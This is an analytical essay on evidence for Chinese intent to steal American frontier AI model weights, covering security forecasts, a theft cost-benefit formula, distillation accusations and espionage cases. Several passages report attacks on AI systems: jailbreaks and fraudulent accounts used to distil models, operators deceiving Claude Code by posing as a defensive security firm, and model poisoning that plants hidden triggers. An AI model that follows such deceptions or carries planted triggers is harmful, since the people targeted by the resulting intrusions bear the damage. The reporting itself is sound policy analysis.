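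Dean's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, gives stricter definitions. A company reaches a security level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attacker of the matching capacity who tries to steal its model weights in under two months. Like RAND, Dean assumes that the attacker will try. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the second level at the end of 2024, mainly because so many employees could work with the weights, and that Google might be at the third.

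The 95 percent threshold makes it easy to misread a company's failure to reach the highest level. A company that could defeat 94 percent of top-priority state operations would fall short of that level. If the chance of such an operation was 0.2, the chance of a successful one would be 0.2 × 0.06, or about 1 percent. Dean thought real companies were much further from the highest level than this hypothetical one, but "not secure against China at level 5" can describe anything from a small risk of theft to near-certain theft.

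For his forecasts, Dean also used anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. One asked whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He reports a strong consensus that one would, and takes it as a sign that security was far too weak to stop a state.

The answers must also reflect what the respondents thought about intent. Someone who thinks the chance of a theft is 90 percent must think the chance of at least one attempt is 90 percent or more. They could still expect most attempts to fail. If there are ten independent attempts before 2030, each with a 21 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90 percent. The question also covered every state and every frontier American model over several years, so a respondent could confidently answer yes and still doubt that China will steal from a particular company. The poll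 would have been much more informative if Dean had asked separately about attempts and about success. It shows that people who work on AI security expected a theft, but not how much of that expectation came from their knowledge of security and how much from their views about foreign governments, on which they may have had no special expertise.

Dean does estimate one quantity that depends on an adversary's efforts, the share of American employees with access to important secrets who are passing them to China. He assumes that this share starts at about 0.5 percent and peaks at 1 percent in 2026. He based the starting figure on the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Readers can at least see this assumption and argue with it. But Soviet intelligence was trying hard to penetrate the Manhattan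 Project, so the comparison already supposes that China gives AI companies a similar priority.

### Claims that the spying has already succeeded

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) state that all the frontier AI laboratories in the United States are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has infiltrated them. They also report that insiders told them during an earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

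If this is true, much of the argument about future intent is unnecessary. A state that regularly steals weights has already shown that it has the will, ability and opportunity to do so. But "penetrated" could mean that one employee talks to a Chinese official, that hackers can read some email, or that they can copy the weights whenever they like. Only the last would be a theft of weights, and the first two would be much weaker evidence of what China intends.

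The public examples that Harris and Harris cite are reasonable evidence that Chinese hackers and firms want American technology and sometimes get it. They include the emails to OpenAI staff, the Google engineer, and a stolen Microsoft key that gave Chinese hackers access to data on the company's cloud servers. None of them is a theft of a frontier model's weights, so they do not establish the stronger claim. For that, readers have to trust unnamed insiders, whose evidence they cannot examine. The insiders might have seen records of a theft, or might have been repeating what colleagues assumed. One described a joke in his laboratory that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, "because probably all of our [stuff] is being spied on". The word "probably" suggests that he did not know whether the lab was being spied on.

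Harris and Harris spoke to more than 100 specialists for the 2025 report, including people who had run hacking operations for states, so their account of what such operations can achieve deserves some weight. They also describe a possible future theft in which China sees that an American company is close to building an AI far more capable than people, takes what it needs, sabotages the company, and gives the technology to Chinese firms. They call this "a very real possibility", which is milder than their language about the present.

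The warnings are hard to reconcile. If states were regularly stealing leading models' weights by early 2024, Aschenbrenner was probably wrong that such thefts were not yet worth much to China, unless the thieves were mostly from elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, China has been stealing secrets for years but treats the weights as a much harder target, and takes them only in 2027. Someone who cites all three as independent support for the same danger overlooks their disagreement about what has already happened.

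Later writers have tended to repeat the stronger claims. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wrote that Chinese intelligence services were "very likely targeting" American AI laboratories, and later in the same article called the danger "an active siege". He relied heavily on the Gladstone report, and also quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's description of the companies as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Andreessen had gone on to write that China was downloading the companies' research every night, but had introduced this as "my own assumption".

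Arnold also had some independent evidence, an FBI statement that it was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. That supports the view that China is generally disposed to steal technology, but the figure covers every kind of case and does not separate out those involving AI. Arnold recommends strict government-backed security for the most dangerous models. He could be right even if no siege is under way, because he also argues that secure data centres take years to build.

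The claim about China's intent at the July 2026 hearing was also inferred from the value of the target. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, told the committee that if you were China's Ministry of State Security, "you're looking at frontier model companies". This is a plausible guess about what a competent spy service would want, but as far as Defense One reports, Cilluffo did not cite an intercepted order or a particular operation. The headline nevertheless states that spies are already targeting the laboratories. Some of the former officials may have known of secret evidence, but the public cannot give them credit for evidence it has not seen.

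Much of the other testimony concerned opportunity. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen behind and that the campaign against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. His testimony is a good reason to think that spying is easier than it should be, whatever China's leaders have decided about AI.

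The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has offered firmer evidence, but it concerns the use of models rather than their theft. In its published testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum described attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea who had used advanced AI agents to carry out cyber operations, while admitting that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate". These attackers have shown that they want the capabilities of frontier models. But they can use a model without stealing its weights, and a hacker who can get what he needs through an ordinary account has less reason to attempt theft. He would have more reason if the developer blocked his account or the model refused to help, because nobody could monitor or restrict his use of a stolen copy.

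## China's reasons to steal model weights or to leave them

Even a very valuable American model may not be worth stealing if China already has one nearly as good. China, like a hacker with an ordinary account, may also be able to get what it wants without stealing the weights. Many warnings nonetheless assume that China will take the weights of American models once they are valuable enough.

### The thief's calculation

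A state that attempts no theft keeps its best substitute, perhaps a model that one of its own companies built. If it tries and fails, it still has the substitute. Only success changes what it has, so the expected gain from trying is:

Gain = P(success) × (value of stolen model − value of best substitute) − cost of operation − P(exposure) × penalty

The penalty is whatever the state suffers if others find out that it was responsible, such as sanctions or retaliation.

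Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the model is worth 100, the operation costs 5 and the penalty for exposure is 20. The chance of success is 0.6 and the chance of exposure is 0.5. If the substitute is worth 80, the expected gain from stealing is 0.6 × (100 − 80) − 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −3, and the state does better to leave the model alone. If the substitute is worth 40, the expected gain is 0.6 × (100 − 40) − 5 − 0.5 × 20 = 21, and the state has good reason to steal. The hackers' capability and the model's value are the same in both cases.

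On these figures, theft is worthwhile only if the stolen model is worth at least 25 units more than the substitute. Near that threshold, skill can change the decision. With the better substitute, raising the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 changes the net value of theft from −3 to +1, and so does cutting the chance of exposure from 0.5 to 0.3. But if the stolen model is worth less than 15 units more than the substitute, even certain success would not make theft worthwhile unless it also took fewer resources or became harder to trace.

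Nobody outside the Chinese government knows the real figures, and its leaders may also misjudge them. The formula also treats the state as a single decision-maker. An intelligence officer might be promoted for a theft and leave diplomats to deal with the penalty, so an intelligence service may attempt thefts that are bad for the country as a whole.

### Lohn's account of China's motives

Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at CSET that studies AI and cybersecurity, testified on 30 April 2026 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently" but were growing.

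One reason to steal the weights is that the leading models had begun to give their users an advantage in hacking. In 2025 the company XBow found more software flaws than any human on a leaderboard for such discoveries, and Anthropic's Mythos model had drawn much attention from security specialists. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, so Lohn argued that China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Companies that use AI to find flaws also had a backlog of thousands that nobody had yet fixed, which made these companies more tempting targets.

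In the formula, the hacking advantage raises the value of the stolen model, and withholding the model leaves China with a worse substitute. The backlog of flaws is a separate target. It is much smaller than a set of weights and a spy could use it at once, although each flaw becomes less useful as people fix it. Someone who breaks into an AI company may therefore want the backlog and not the model. Lohn also slightly overstates the need to steal Mythos, because a spy could try it from inside the network of an organisation permitted to use it.

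Lohn then gave reasons to doubt that China wants American models as much as Americans might suppose. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI whatever it costs, while China is trying to spread its AI as widely as possible with free models that are good enough for many purposes. He warned against projecting the American fixation on the most advanced models onto China, which would be mirror-imaging. China blocks American AI services. The United States had loosened its export controls on AI chips in late 2025, but the commerce secretary had just told the Senate that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn thought the Chinese government preferred to build up its own industry, even if that meant shortages.

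He also thought China might distrust American models. A foreign supplier could cut off access in a crisis, and a model may carry its makers' views or hidden triggers. Researchers had shown that 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger, and code leaked from Anthropic included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

Lohn concluded that China's incentives to steal American AI were "mixed", though China was certainly taking steps to acquire the technology. It had lured or coerced researchers to move to China, Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the three leading American developers had accused China of training copies on their models' outputs, but none of these examples is a theft of weights.

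His evidence of restraint applies less to theft than to trade. A government that refuses to buy foreign chips because it wants to be self-reliant may be all the more willing to steal foreign technology. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that Beijing values having the weights themselves because its ministries, banks and armed forces can then run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can switch it off. Stolen weights would meet that need, but the fear of hidden triggers would remain, so Chinese engineers would have to test a stolen model before anyone trusted it with important work.

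Lohn also thought AI could let Chinese hackers pursue more targets, although he called this risk "more hypothetical than realized". He expected thieves to be able to copy more of what they need to use a stolen design, because companies that reorganise their work around AI write down know-how that used to exist only in their engineers' heads. His recommendations included specific federal security rules for large AI developers. He also wanted Congress, before helping developers with energy, finance or regulation, to demand assurances that they can protect their technology.

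### What stolen weights are good for

The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that he says he wrote hastily, lists the main possibilities. Leaving aside the case of an AI that copies itself, they are:

| Use | Banerjee's assessment |
|---|---|
| Sell the public access to the model | Unprofitable, because the original developer has more chips and can charge less |
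| Learn how to build better models | Limited, because weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its makers trained it |
| Remove the safeguards | Useful for mass surveillance or weapons development |
| Sell the weights to another state | Might fetch $100 million or more, but probably not if free models are only months behind |
| Use an unreleased model to speed up AI research | Valuable if the speed-up is large |
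| Publish the weights out of conviction | Unlikely for a state, which would expose itself |

For a state that is trying to catch up, the most important use of stolen weights is in AI research. Banerjee imagines a rival state stealing an internal OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster, and getting the same speedup in its own research. The real gain would probably be smaller, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In *AI 2027*, China runs the stolen model and still progresses at only half the American pace, mainly because it lacks computing power.

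Removing safeguards matters less to China than to a terrorist group. Chinese engineers can already modify the open-weight models (those with published weights) that their own companies release, so a stolen model would help them only to the extent that it is more capable than those.

Banerjee also explains why a state would keep a stolen model hidden. A developer could train its model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service. Exposure would harm the state diplomatically and lead the developer to tighten its security, so the thief might have only one chance to steal a model. Banerjee himself would not be surprised if there were many chances, because security is hard. If he is right that a state would hide a stolen model, the absence of Chinese companies selling stolen American models is weak evidence that nobody has stolen one.

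*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at about $200 million. On RAND's scale, a standard state operation costs up to $10 million, so a successful theft at that level would be much cheaper than training. A top-priority operation costs up to $1 billion, which could be five times the cost of training. Theft could still be worth the money at that price, because the $200 million buys a model that is probably some months behind the best.

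China's shortage of chips increases its need for a stolen model but limits how much it could use one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, and Cheung and Wang also report his estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The shortage makes it harder for China to train a good substitute, which increases the gain from theft, but it also limits how many copies of a stolen model China could run. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese developers have adjusted to the shortage partly by spending engineers' time on adapting models to Chinese chips. They would presumably have to do the same for a stolen model. American export controls may therefore make China keener to steal a model for hacking, where a modest number of copies could be very useful, but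 less able to benefit from stealing one for research.

### Why China steals only once in *AI 2027*

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model, in February 2027 and does not steal those of any later model. In an online discussion, a reader called it naive to think that a state with spies inside the company could get the weights only once or twice. One of the scenario's writers replied that another theft was very plausible and that the choice had been "a toss up".

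The reply gave two reasons for stopping at one theft. First, OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. Second, China would be only two or three months behind by then, so it would gain too little to justify the extra cost. In the units used above, suppose the next American model is worth 120 and the stolen one, which China would otherwise keep using, is worth 100. If the chance of success falls to 0.3 and the cost rises to 10, the expected gain is 0.3 × 20 − 10 − 10 = −14. The expected gain from the first theft might have been +21.

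The argument about the short lag fits poorly with the rest of the story. By June 2027 OpenBrain's AIs make about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every month, so a two-month lag is like a two-year lag at the old pace. China's leaders seem to notice this. In August the doves among them suggest trying harder to steal the weights again, while the hawks urge action against Taiwan. The penalty for the first theft was also light. The President ordered cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they did no serious immediate damage.

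Better security is a stronger reason, but it takes time. Dean expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month and to help OpenBrain improve its defences. Even so, he thinks a top-priority effort would need about a year to get from the third security level to the fifth. Another participant, who had become less confident in limiting the data that leaves OpenBrain's data centres, guessed that China would probably have stolen the weights again.

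### What China can get without stealing weights

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and published its weights. Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that it was likely the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed about as well as the best American models available.

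Estimates of the remaining gap range from four months to two years. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts the Silicon Valley consensus at roughly six months. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Liang told his investors two years, but he based that on China's shortage of computing power, while the shorter estimates compare models that people can use. American companies also have unreleased models, so the gap between each side's best models is probably wider than the gap between their public ones.

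How much a six-month lag matters can depend on what the model is used for. A ministry summarising documents loses very little by using an older model. A hacking unit may lose much more, because defenders with the newer model can find and fix software flaws first. Webster reports that American and British government testers rated recent Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones at offensive cyber tasks. China's own models are therefore weakest as substitutes for stolen ones in offensive cyber, where Lohn saw the motive for theft growing.

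Chinese models may not stay weak for long. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable by March 2027. If these forecasts are right, China will have less reason to steal the models that worried people in the spring of 2026, but American developers will have newer ones. China's incentive to steal those depends on how much AI improves in the months that separate the two countries. If progress speeds up, closing the same six-month gap becomes more valuable.

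Chinese companies can also distil American models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that US agencies had accused six companies of doing so on an industrial scale. A commenter on Sentinel's blog pointed out that Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had also bought ordinary commercial access to American models. Neither route works for a model that its developer keeps to itself. Anthropic eventually released a weakened version of Mythos, but a rival could not use it to distil the abilities that Anthropic had removed.

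Hiring can also substitute for theft, mainly as a way to get algorithmic secrets. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading American company know its methods well enough to reproduce secrets from memory, and a rival can recruit one of them without breaking into anything. China would still have to train its own model, but it would learn much more about how to build the next one than it could from stolen weights.

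These alternatives make theft unattractive for most models that the public can use. A withheld model with a large advantage in hacking or AI research is much harder to replace, so restricting access to keep it from dangerous users also gives China more reason to steal it. The restriction can still be justified, because releasing the model would give everyone its abilities.

### How highly Beijing ranks frontier AI

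How far China's leaders would go to close the gap depends on how important they think the most advanced models are. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the government wants AI in use across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. But it describes officials who care most about adoption and control. Even the country's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned publicly in September that AI could endanger China's political security. He didn't mention a plan to steal models, but this isn't evidence either way, since a spy chief would be unlikely to announce one.

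China specialists disagree about whether the country's leaders are seeking AGI. In a Jamestown Foundation article, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) calls AGI a top-priority project in the party's technology planning. He points to a state-backed institute for general AI that opened in Beijing in 2020, and quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. Johnson thinks Xi gave equal weight to frontier research and to spreading AI through the economy, because each helps the other.

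A month earlier, an article in The Wire China had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AGI, that the top leaders "have yet to make it a national priority or target". Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, also thought that Chinese policymakers cared more about efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. Part of the disagreement is over the party's phrase "new generation AI". Johnson thinks it includes general intelligence, so he finds support for AGI in speeches that other readers would read as being about AI in general.

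Xi's meetings with AI companies are also ambiguous. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic notes that hardware makers and carmakers got the best seats at one such meeting. The sceptic argues that a handshake with DeepSeek's founder did not mean the state would pay for his path to AGI.

At a 2025 event in Washington, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not already done more to destabilise relations. He said that if he were Xi and believed what American developers were saying, he would find the lead "nearly intolerable". AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) answers that Chinese policymakers care far more about the near-term spread of AI. Webster suggests that being slightly behind also has advantages, because if advanced models cause unexpected disasters, the Americans will probably encounter them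 first and Chinese officials will have time to react. A leader who thinks this way would see less value in closing the last six months of the gap.

Attitudes may have changed since 2025. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, saw Xi's attendance at the World AI Conference in July 2026 as a push to turn AI from a technological priority into a pillar of geopolitical strategy. Xi praised open source there, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, describes China as having gone "all in" on it. But Chinese officials have met leading companies to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to Cheung and Wang, officials suggested treating the leakage or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Some officials evidently think China's own models are worth stealing, which makes it harder to believe that they see no value in America's.

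### The best case that the intent already exists

One argument that China already intends to steal weights rests on its record. Lohn traces Chinese hacking of American targets back more than twenty years, including the theft of intellectual property from large technology companies in 2009. He recalls hopes around 2015 that China might give up spying for commercial gain, and says he hears less of that optimism now. An intelligence service with standing instructions to collect valuable technology would not need a new order from Xi to target an AI company.

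The case for expecting theft also rests on AI's importance to the party. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the party treats AI as a tool of statecraft and put it first among the frontier technologies in its Five-Year Plan, ahead of quantum computing and fusion. It also finds that the party seeks an advantage at every stage of the AI supply chain, including through distillation and banned chips. On this view, China has shown that it wants what American models can do and will break American rules to get it, so theft is the obvious next step now that some of the best models are unavailable to customers.

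Public documents about adoption and openness do little to rebut this, because China has hidden strategic projects before. It kept its nuclear weapons programme highly classified in the early years. In July 2026 four ChinaTalk contributors gave estimates from 10 to 45 percent for the chance that Beijing would keep a Chinese model as powerful as Mythos secret. The government would certainly hide an order to steal another developer's model, given that it might hide even one of its own.

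This is a strong case that China is interested in frontier models' weights and disposed to take them. Chinese intelligence would probably do so if it could do it easily and with little risk of exposure. The case that China has decided to mount a major operation against a well-defended company is weaker, because the record covers many kinds of technology, and distillation and chip smuggling would also be expected if China had found easier ways to catch up. The absence of a publicly known order is consistent with both a secret order and no order at all.

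## What the conduct of Chinese companies and agencies shows about intent

Since no order to steal a model's weights is public, outsiders have to judge China's intent from what its companies and agencies have done. American companies and officials published a good deal about this in 2026. Most of it concerns Chinese companies that copied the abilities of American models through customer accounts, but commentators have cited it as evidence that the Chinese state is stealing American AI. Several claims lie between the two:

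| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company wants American AI technology | Its products, hiring and purchases |
| It breaks contracts or laws to get the technology | Account records, payments, traffic traced to its staff |
| The Chinese government knows | Reports to officials; intercepted messages |
| The government directs it | Instructions, contracts or money from officials |
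| The government orders the theft of weights | A request for the files; an officer running the operation; a recruited employee who can reach them |

The claims are ranked by how much they bear on whether a state plans to take weights, from least to most. A state need not follow this sequence, since an intelligence service could order a theft of weights without telling any company that builds models. More evidence for one claim does little to establish the next. Finding a thousand more fraudulent accounts would make it more certain that a company breaks the rules, but would not show whether anyone had told it to.

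A case from another industry shows what evidence of a state order looks like. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker, and asked him for design information and a list of the files on his work laptop. American prosecutors had the messages, and in 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu of trying to steal the company's secrets. The evidence identified the officer, his target and the information he wanted. The case also gives good reason to think that Chinese intelligence will go after a foreign company's secrets when it values them enough.

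### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about the Chinese developer DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote it as saying that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Defense One (2026) quotes a more cautious passage, in which OpenAI described activity "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distil its models. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI also mentioned Chinese university laboratories. Most Chinese universities belong to the state, but a professor's use of ChatGPT to train a model does not show that the government ordered it.

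Eleven days later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gave separate figures for each:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | Anthropic's basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request data traced to specific researchers |
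| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of computers, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, which gets most of the attention in Washington, accounted for only about 1 percent of these exchanges, and MiniMax for almost four-fifths.

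This is strong evidence that the companies wanted Claude's abilities and broke Anthropic's rules to get them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so even a programmer in China who only wants help with code has to break a rule to use it. The pattern of requests is better evidence of distillation. Anthropic describes near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which an ordinary customer would have little reason to do.

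Anthropic had an interest in making the accusation because it competes with these companies and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. It did not publish the underlying records. Still, it named the companies with high confidence and said other firms had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

In the post, Anthropic mentions foreign laboratories "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", but does not allege that the party ordered any of the three campaigns. The nearest thing to evidence of state influence is that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Chinese developers have to censor their models, so DeepSeek had a reason to do this whether or not any official knew where the answers came from.

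### How the April memorandum became an accusation of espionage

On 23 April 2026 the White House made the same complaint as the companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In the passage that Asia Times quotes, he wrote that foreign entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), to "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". He described them as "principally based in China" and, as Defense One points out, named no companies.

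The phrase "based in China" gives a company's location but doesn't identify whom it works for. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), an Associated Press story, kept the phrase. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) changed it to "China-backed actors", which adds a claim of sponsorship. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) attributed the espionage to China itself and reported that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models.

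Kratsios's descriptions fit distilled copies better than stolen weights, though a reader of the *Examiner* could easily conclude that the White House had accused China of stealing weights. An account and a jailbreak let someone use a model without breaking into the network where the company keeps it. The *Examiner* itself adds that, according to Kratsios, the foreign actors could not reproduce the full capabilities of American AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports his warning about products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

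The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. In that reply, the embassy did not distinguish between the claim about companies, for which there is good evidence, and the claim about the state.

### Six companies, and a government that probably knew

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, made the most detailed official accusation. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's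 Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model whose weights Moonshot published in July, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of how these companies build models. Scale alone is weak support for this. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens from American models would be less than a tenth of a percent of that. But this comparison may understate distillation's importance, because CNAS (2026) explains that distillation can contribute at different stages of training, and later stages use much less data. DeepSeek has said that one late stage in training its R1 model used about 800,000 examples. A company could therefore depend heavily on a fairly small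 number of good answers, but one would need to see how it used them to know whether it did.

Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. Perhaps the agencies combined several periods, or meant later versions of the Chinese models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so Moonshot could have trained on its outputs without deceiving anybody. The companies' own reports support much of the main accusation, so these apparent errors do not undermine it, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

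The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. The agencies gave no reason alongside the judgment. Stan reads it as awareness, not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing. This goes further than the agencies' phrase, which covers only awareness and leaves open whether Beijing encouraged or directed the campaigns. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* names only China, although the article names the companies and quotes the hedge.

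By the time of the advisory, the Chinese government certainly knew what the companies were accused of. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their accusations in February, and the embassy had answered the White House in April. The claim that the government was aware by then is therefore very modest. The more useful questions are whether officials knew in 2024 and 2025, and what they did about it.

If Chinese officials knew about the distillation and did nothing, they probably don't mind it and may well be pleased, because Beijing can restrain its technology companies when it wants to. In 2020, for example, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's enormous share sale two days before trading was due to begin. But tolerating distillation takes no effort and has so far brought little punishment, so it is weak evidence that the government would run an expensive operation to steal model weights.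 To show that the government directed the distillation, investigators would need evidence such as a ministry's request for a particular American capability, or state money going to the proxy networks that sell access.

A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development in AI, and Stan reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### Cases closer to the state

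Ties to the armed forces could link a company's conduct to the state. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covered a claim that China was distilling the models to power military AI. Chinese forces benefit from the distillation if they use the resulting models, but they may have had no part in making them, because anyone can download models such as Kimi K3. An army contract that was signed before the distillation began and specified which abilities to copy would be much better evidence that the state directed the work.

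In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer also known as Leon, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors had first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, and added the other charges in 2025.

According to the Justice Department, Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

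The jury that convicted Ding of economic espionage did not have to find that he worked for Chinese intelligence. A thief commits economic espionage if he intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, even if the government never asked for it. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled bodies build a supercomputer and design chips.

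Ding went further than the distillers, because he stole confidential files from inside a company and intended the Chinese state to benefit. The evidence that the state directed him is much weaker. A talent programme is a general invitation to bring skills and technology to China, and some applicants will bring stolen technology. Such programmes support the view that China is disposed to reward people who arrive with foreign technology. Ding's case would resemble Xu's if there were messages in which an official asked him for Google's files. He took infrastructure designs rather than model weights, but an employee who can copy a thousand files unnoticed might be able to take weights too.

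*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from early December, discusses Megaspeed, a customer of the chip designer Nvidia. Megaspeed's chief executive is an alleged Chinese spy. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had not believed she was an intelligence asset and that the US government had never warned him about her. If investigators prove the allegation and show that an intelligence service used Megaspeed to obtain chips, they will have established that the Chinese state directed the acquisition of AI hardware. That would make it more plausible that the state would also order the acquisition of AI models. But buying restricted chips through a friendly company is a very different operation from copying files out of an AI developer's network.

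In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The operators split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Some security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces that outsiders could check.

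If Anthropic identified the hackers correctly, people working for the Chinese state valued a frontier model enough to deceive its maker, but Anthropic did not report that they had tried to copy the model's weights. If the same group probed the systems where Anthropic stores its models, that would be evidence of a different and much more alarming intent.

### One campaign, or six companies with the same problem

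Some analysts attribute all this to one adversary. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) treats the memo about DeepSeek as a sign of "China's reliance on model distillation" to get around chip controls. FDD is the think tank that criticised the 2026 intelligence assessment as too mild. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, calls the campaigns industrial-scale theft. It warns that abilities gained this way could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services through military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian technology available to the military.

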